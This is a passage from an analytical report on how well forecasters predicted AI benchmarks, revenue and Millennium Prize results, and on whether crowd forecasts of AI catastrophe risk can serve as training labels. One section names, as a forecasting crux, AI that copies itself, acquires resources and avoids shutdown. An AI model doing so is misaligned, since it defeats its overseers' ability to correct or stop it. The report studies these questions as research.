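The participants were also reasonably well calibrated. They could add a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. But only 127 to 149 people gave a valid range for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

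The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. The overall median was accurate because it combined forecasts from people who didn't know about o3 with forecasts from people who overreacted to it. Epoch AI's own analyst had expected a score clearly above 50% and later attributed this partly to overreacting to o3.

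The benchmark results are themselves inexact. The RE-Bench record came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher but were not tested. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters had predicted scores on a partly different test. Outcomes from benchmarks like these are therefore noisy training labels too.

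A few dozen participants explained their forecasts. On Cybench, some thought the tasks were hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. A forecaster who expected this could be right about what AI can do and still forecast too low a record. For example, if she expects models to reach 80% but thinks there is an even chance that nobody publishes a score above 45%, her expected value for the published record is 62.5%.

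On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to improve their scores on this benchmark, and that progress is usually fast once a benchmark is half solved. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is puzzled that the record stopped at 80.9%. In its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, which is close to the forecast of 88%.

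### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The survey also covered effects outside the laboratory, where the forecasts were less accurate.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |
| Will OpenAI's rating of cybersecurity risk rise from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
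| Will its rating of risk from model autonomy rise from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rise from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |

Part of the revenue error came from the question. AI Digest gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was already about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the later figure would give

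$$6.4 \times \frac{16}{4.7} \approx 21.8$$

billion dollars. The old figure therefore explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. This is a shared error of an unusual kind, because everyone who relied on the printed number started too low, whatever they believed about AI. The rest of the shortfall came from growth itself. Many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

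The risk ratings came from a framework that OpenAI published in 2023. The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. However, three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters reliably.

To be rated "high" on chemical and biological risk, a model had to either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help someone with basic training create a threat. Many forecasters doubted that models could invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would help people with only basic training, and Epoch's analyst thinks GPT-5.2 met this second condition. The analyst compares the error to the experts' forecasts that AI would match virologists on a test later than it did.

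This result is in some tension with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with mid-2025 models succeeded no more often than novices without them. Both findings could be right, because GPT-5.2 is a later model. Still, a label for "AI gives novices meaningful help" would depend on whether the developer took it from OpenAI's rating or from the trial.

Forecasters overestimated public concern, which rose only from about 0.4% to 0.625%. Many may have chosen a round number without much thought. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics, economics and culture, and the forecast of public opinion fits that pattern. But the forecasters' revenue forecast was much too low, so they didn't overestimate all of AI's effects.

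### People who already expected fast progress

AI Digest found most of its participants through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less.

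Their results therefore don't show that forecasters in general have adjusted. People who always expect fast progress will do well in a year of fast progress. Similarly, the XPT's experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. A year of slow progress would test whether the survey's participants knew something about 2025 or only shared an expectation of fast progress that happened to be right that year.

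Epoch AI made a partial check by dividing participants according to when they expected machines to surpass people at every task. Those who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.39). But 90% of the participants expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison included few people who expected slow progress.

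Accurate benchmark forecasts also do not settle long-range questions. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who took part in Hypermind's contest, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think high benchmark scores mean. A developer who needs labels for 2050 could not choose between two such forecasters by checking their benchmark forecasts.

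### LEAP's early benchmark results

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this selection. Its 339 experts are people policymakers might plausibly consult, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. These participants are closer than the open survey's respondents to the people a developer would probably ask for labels.

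In the first three rounds, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasts varied little between types of expert, such as computer scientists and economists. The median expert expected far slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

One of the first LEAP forecasts that could be compared with a result was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the "hard" problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

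This apparent error of about five years comes from a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the announcement. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that some model could already solve.

With only 15 problems, luck can affect the score considerably. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 independent problems about 5% of the time. If four such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 18%. The 95% confidence interval for a score of five out of 15 is 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' 14%.

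The experts were still wrong, because the question was about the best score, which can't end up below 33%. They forecast that about two of the 15 problems would be solved, one more than the best models had already solved. But one small test is weak evidence of how far they underestimated AI's programming ability.

The forecasts of METR's "time horizon" look better at first. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of work by a human expert, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 of the longest horizon that AI systems would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey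 opened.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median, and later models can raise the answer but not lower it, because the question is about the longest horizon of the year. For the experts' median to be right, the record could rise by only another 18 minutes in more than seven months.

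### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of six famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The six remain from a list of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had already solved the seventh, the Poincaré conjecture.

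LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts, with a median of 20.5% for 2030 compared with the experts' 20.4%.

On September 8, 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day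 with several proof checkers.

If the experts' 10% probability by the end of 2027 is spread evenly over time, it implies about a 5% chance by November 2026. One surprise of that size doesn't prove that the forecasters shared an error. The second solution adds little evidence, because the same jump in AI's mathematical ability probably produced both solutions.

Some other crowds gave higher probabilities. Metaculus (2024) opened a question in October 2024 that required AI to solve a problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. At one point, forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030, higher than the chance LEAP's experts gave to AI merely providing "substantial assistance" by the end of 2030. But only 17 people had made forecasts, and their median date was December 2035. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 forecasters gave a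 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, with no deadline.

### Why panelists gave low probabilities

The panelists' written reasons make it possible to see where the forecasts came from. Many of those with low forecasts relied on a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. People had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

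$$1 - e^{-t/25}$$

| Deadline | Years from the survey | Chance at the historical rate | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 2.3 | 9% | 10% |
| End of 2030 | 5.3 | 19% | 20% |
| End of 2040 | 15.3 | 46% | 60% |

The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost exactly what the historical rate implies if AI contributes to every solution, so they allow for hardly any acceleration from AI. The match may be partly a coincidence, because individual experts reasoned in different ways and a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. But a model trained on the median forecasts would learn to predict roughly the rate of progress that mathematicians had achieved without AI.

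The base rate also depends on the starting date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, counted from when mathematicians first posed the problems and put their average age at roughly 100 years. At a rate of one solution in about 700 problem-years, the chance that at least one of the remaining six will be solved by the end of 2030 is only 4%.

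Mayland nevertheless gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by a January 2025 statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a group of mathematicians might be within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or distrusted company announcements. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems.

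Hassabis's prediction was only slightly early. OpenAI, rather than his own company, finished first and announced its Navier–Stokes solution about 20 months after he spoke. Panelists who gave his statement no weight discarded information from someone who could see unpublished work. Still, believing company leaders as a general rule would be risky, since they have a commercial interest in optimism.

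Other disagreements were about what AI systems can do. Panelists with high forecasts pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and rising scores on FrontierMath. One mathematician replied that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted students to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Several panelists thought the Millennium problems needed new concepts that current models couldn't produce, and some thought AI would need entirely new architectures.

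Some of these were fair descriptions of AI in August 2025, but the question was about the models that companies would build over the next two to fifteen years. An expert who knows exactly what current systems can't do can still forecast badly if she expects those limits to last.

### What counts as solved

Some forecasts for 2027 were low because of the prize rules rather than AI's ability. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only if at least two years have passed since its publication in a qualifying outlet and mathematicians generally accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. Mayland concluded that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to be recognized by the end of 2027, so he gave recognition by then only a 2% chance.

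Under the criteria that Murphy and colleagues print, the question resolves yes if there are "credible reports" from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. The criteria don't mention winning the prize. AI assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably could not have been produced without it. If there are no credible reports, the question resolves no.

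By early December 2026, the evidence supported either reading for the 2027 deadline. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance". This could be the credible report that the criteria require. But the institute also said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and it defended its unhurried evaluation. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the hypothesis as solved mathematically but still "active" in the institute's listing. Alpöge released code without a conventional paper, so the two-year wait may not have begun.

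Navier–Stokes is a weaker case for a yes because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as "apparently" settled. AI's role is easier to establish. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The Riemann proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

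Which forecast scores better depends on how the question is read. If the 2027 question resolves yes, the experts' 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and Mayland's 2% gets 0.96. If it resolves no, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0004, and Mayland looks like the better forecaster. His score doesn't measure how well he predicted AI's mathematical ability in either case, because he based the 2% on the institute's rules.

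This also limits what a developer can learn from the outcome label. A 0 for 2027 would be correct under the strict reading, but a model trained on it without the criteria might learn that AI had not solved a Millennium problem by then. The waiting period matters less for the 2030 question. If journals publish the proofs promptly, two years could pass before that deadline, although the institute might still take longer.

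### The superforecasters' revisions

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype, also underestimated progress.

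By then, LEAP's superforecasters had already raised their estimates of AI's importance considerably. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The most common estimate among superforecasters was level 7 in 2025, chosen by 38%, and level 8 in 2026, chosen by 43%.

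These revisions can't be scored, because nobody will settle the question, but they show that the superforecasters responded to the news. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, while the experts' is 2030 and the public's is 2037. They also expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts, in 2047 instead of 2050, although the answer to that question depends on what most panelists will say.

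Both groups appear to expect progress on long tasks to slow down sharply. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months from the April record. At that pace, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the experts expect it to reach eight hours only at the end of 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 takes more than three years. The superforecasters expect it to reach eight hours in 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

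Forecasters can reasonably expect some slowdown. In LEAP's first round, the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI progress would stay near its 2025 level until 2030, and a chance of stagnation moves the median date later. But forecasters would also predict a seven-month pace followed by a much slower one if they had learned to extend recent trends for a few months and kept their old expectations for later years. Labels from such a panel would look accurate in early tests but still contain the old error on the distant questions an oracle needs them for.

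The revisions also make it harder to choose between the panels. A developer who chose experts over superforecasters in 2026 because experts forecast AI progress better in the XPT would get the forecast of slower progress on eight-hour tasks.

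## Estimates of extinction risk, which no outcome can check

An oracle built to assess AI risk would most need labels for questions about catastrophe and extinction. XPT participants forecast both, and Hadshar reports the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
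|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. Estimates from outside the tournament are even further apart. Hadshar lists one of 0.0005% by 2120 and one of 10% by the same year. The second is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who counted any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, not only extinction. When the organizers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters' estimates were lower.

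Waiting until 2100 would barely help anyone decide between the two medians. People alive then could only observe that humanity had survived, which had a 99.62% chance according to the superforecasters' median and a 97% chance according to the experts'. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, so someone who was equally confident in both medians at the start would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'.

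Analysts already use such forecasts in place of outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, treats the XPT's estimates as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, though it warns that they may be wrong.

Estimates also depend on the format of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give extinction risks as odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters and experts have more practice with small probabilities, so the format would probably affect them much less. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100.

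### Paying forecasters when there is no outcome

In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run indicators are hard to find. They would add measures of how well people predict each other's judgments. The main one is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had proposed for questions that nobody can settle. It works as follows:

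1. The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two separate teams.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organizers calculate both medians once everyone has answered.
4. Each forecaster's prize shrinks with the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median.

The other team's median is a proxy label used to train people instead of a model. The hope is that a forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully will do the same, because the true answer is the one they are most likely to agree on.

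Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Anna always does the serious work, the others know someone like her is taking part, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number, then only agreement on 500 million is stable.

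Their formal model shows where accuracy comes from. Each forecaster receives a signal θᵢ, which varies randomly around the true answer θ. She cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize, which depends on the average forecast f̄, with weight π. Her best forecast is

$$f_i = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta\mid\theta_i] + \pi\,E[\bar f\mid\theta_i]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

A forecaster with no other information reports her own signal, because it is her best guess about both the truth, θ, and the average forecast. The signals vary around θ, so the average forecast converges on θ.

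This assumes that the signals are unbiased. If they varied around θ + *b* and nobody knew it, every forecaster would still report her signal and the average would converge on θ + *b*. A larger prize would lead forecasters to make more effort, which in the model makes the signals less noisy but leaves *b* unchanged.

A forecaster who notices that both teams share an error has a reason to repeat it. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%, but only one forecaster knows this and everyone else on both teams believes it is 0.4%. She is scored against the other team's median, so she gets a perfect score if she reports 0.4% and finishes last, 4.6 percentage points off, if she reports 5%. Witkowski and colleagues' proof about biased proxies implies the same incentive.

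Karger and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that in a tournament of people with strong records, assuming that the others are biased is no longer a good strategy, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. That reply is reasonable for elections or economic output, but the XPT's benchmark results make it much weaker for AI.

They also considered a forecaster who has found evidence that the other team lacks. She would do best to ignore it, so they recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that the whole team misses it is

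$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

But forecasters who read the same news tend to miss the same things, as the XPT's superforecasters did at first with Minerva.

Reciprocal scoring worked almost as well as scoring on outcomes in an experiment with short-range questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcomes, and a second, scored reciprocally, for being close to a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The median accuracy scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a measure that used people's full ranges, the first group's lead over the second was slightly larger, with scores of −0.61 and −0.51.

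The superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure, so the second group was trying to predict good forecasts. The experiment shows that people will work to predict a panel that knows the subject. It did not include a subject on which the panel's members shared a large error.

### Who scored well in the XPT

The XPT used a modified form of reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They could therefore state unusual views without hurting their scores, but they also earned nothing for being right about the distant future.

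A developer might still use the scores to decide whose forecasts to train on, and the choice would change the training labels. Hadshar compares each group with the fifth of its members who best predicted other people's forecasts. In that top fifth, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.088% among superforecasters, down from 0.38% for the whole group, and 0.24% among experts, down from 3%, although the 0.24% comes from only five people.

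There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. If this were also true of long-range questions, that would be a reason to favor the lower estimates. But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Their scores may partly measure how well they know each other's opinions.

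The scores would also favor low estimates if people tend to assume that others think as they do. If so, someone who puts the risk at 20% will overestimate both groups' medians, while someone who puts it at 0.4% will correctly predict at least the superforecasters' median. This explanation fits the published account of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

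### Questions that a later panel will settle

LEAP instead lets a future panel decide questions that have no clear outcome. One of its first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

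On average, experts predicted that rapid progress would receive 23% of the vote and slow progress 28%. These predicted vote shares cannot be converted into probabilities, but the institute's report originally described such figures as the chances that experts gave to each scenario. Bouchard objected to this description in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and the institute later changed the wording.

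For example, one expert might think there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share:

$$0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 24\%$$

A colleague thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance, but that only 60% of the panel would recognize it if it happened and nobody would choose it if it didn't. His best answer is 0.4 × 60%, which is also 24%. A developer who used both answers as probabilities would give the same label to two people who disagree by a factor of two.

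Panelists may not all have answered the same question. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had given his own probability of each scenario. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Anyone who expects less progress than that still has to choose "slow" as the nearest match, so a high share for "slow" would not mean that everything in the description had come true.

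The institute had a good reason for asking about the panel. It wants to find out who forecasts well, and it can score a prediction about a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". The vote is also a better target than a median collected today, because the panelists will have seen five more years of evidence. But it is still an opinion, and any error the panelists share will become part of the official answer. A 2030 panel asked about extinction by 2100 would know more about AI than today's forecasters, but it would not have seen the outcome either.

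### From benchmark errors to risk estimates

Superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores, which gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think they also underestimated its dangers. AI that arrives in 2040 has 60 years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, while AI that arrives in 2090 has only ten. The XPT's teams treated the arrival of sufficiently advanced AI as one of the two central issues in their forecasts of extinction.

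The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the speed of progress matters. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if AI reached certain milestones by 2070, including AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor.

| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Transformative AI (growth above 15% in a year) by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

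The first row differs from the tournament's medians because it includes only people who answered the survey. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume rapid progress. The ratio between the two groups' estimates also shrinks, which suggests that they disagree partly about how fast AI will progress. But under the AGI assumption the gap in percentage points grows from about 1.8 to 5, and this gap is what matters when a model is trained on squared error. Correcting the superforecasters' beliefs about speed would still leave their estimates far from the experts' estimates.

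Some of the increase may also come from the survey's broader question. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the survey question was about human extinction and named no cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%.

Most of the other arguments in the XPT had little to do with the speed of AI progress. Skeptical teams argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Forecasters also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems and whether regulation would work. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the MATH benchmark could still be right about all of these questions.

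A more direct test is to compare the risk estimates of accurate and inaccurate forecasters. In its 2025 scoring of the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In a sample of 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 is enough to be significant, so a strong link would probably have shown up.

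However, this result is based on overall accuracy, which depends mostly on questions about subjects other than AI. It is therefore weak evidence about whether people who forecast AI well have better views on AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly describes using track records for long-range questions as an open problem.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI benchmarks seems to favor their higher estimates of AI extinction risk, but some of the gap between them and the superforecasters may come from a general difference in how people judge extreme risks. The XPT's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is nearly the same, and underestimating AI progress can't explain the nuclear gap. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants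 who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others.

Experts' labels could also be wrong in the other direction. Karger and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them.

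That is a plausible explanation, but the pattern doesn't prove that the long-range forecasts are too high. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people should also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Skeptics also lose the incentive to be careful, since someone who says 0.0001% will never be embarrassed by the outcome. Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the experts and the accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

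### What divided the two sides in 2023

Four months of discussion in the XPT had hardly changed either group's estimates. To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the follow-up study that Karger described, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts, so that group did not represent AI experts in general.

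The participants discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after GPT-4, so even this drop was not entirely due to the debate.

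Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that, among surveyed scholars who had worked with an opponent on a shared study, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new data to argue about, but no experiment can test estimates of extinction risk.

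Both sides of the AI debate expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

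The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that, besides extinction, included a halving of the population and very low well-being. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing. If the skeptics underestimate how quickly AI will take over decisions from people, as superforecasters underestimated its progress on benchmarks, their estimates for this century could be far too low. But no benchmark measures how quickly AI takes over decisions, so the known errors are little evidence of whether the skeptics are making a similar one.

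Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", short-range questions whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. In their example, a skeptic starts at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if the event happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. By their measure, at least half the participants in each group had a question that was roughly this informative or more so.

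One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many other AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects mattered even less.

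These expected changes depend on the participants' own forecasts. A skeptic who thinks a dangerous capability is unlikely to appear by 2030 will expect the answer to change her mind very little, even if seeing the capability appear would alarm her. If she underestimates AI progress, she also underestimates how much she will revise her view of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much anyone should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030.

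Different starting assumptions lay behind the cruxes. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, though a demonstration of dangerous behavior would have made them more concerned. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct when they arrived, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. A training label taken from either group's forecasts reflects that group's assumptions as well as its knowledge of AI.

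Averaging the two groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, gives about 10%, which is far from what either group believed. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to express this kind of uncertainty, because it comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Reporting both numbers shows how much is unknown about the die. A label of 10% for extinction hides this, because it looks the same whether forecasters agree on 10% or are as divided as these two groups were.

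## Language models trained on crowd forecasts or scored against them

Researchers have been training language models on human forecasts since at least 2022, mostly with questions about politics, economics and sports rather than extinction. Newer work trains models on outcomes instead, but it often still uses crowd forecasts to choose the training questions, and many systems receive the crowd's forecast as input before making their own.

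### Crowd forecasts as training targets

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three forecasting platforms on subjects ranging from foreign policy to AI. Of these, 2,985 had not yet resolved, and some were about events decades away. The researchers suggested training on the unresolved questions too, using the crowd forecast as a "high-quality proxy for the ground truth". Steinhardt, one of the researchers, reported the same year how far Hypermind's crowd had underpredicted the MATH score.

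They also used crowd forecasts for questions that had resolved. For each day a question was open, one of their models read a news article and made a forecast. Its training target was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. The model's average accuracy score was 37.8 out of 100, barely above the 37.2 of a simpler model trained without crowd forecasts. But its calibration error was 17%, compared with 40% for the simpler model. The crowd forecasts seem to have improved the model's calibration more than its accuracy. That helps on subjects where the crowd is well calibrated, but on AI it could make a model confident in forecasts that are too low.

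Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used the crowd to choose which of the models' own answers to train on. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Language models made 16 forecasts, with written reasoning, for each question and date.
2. The researchers kept only the forecasts with a better Brier score than the crowd's.
3. They discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's.
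4. They averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's and trained a model to produce the result, along with the reasoning.

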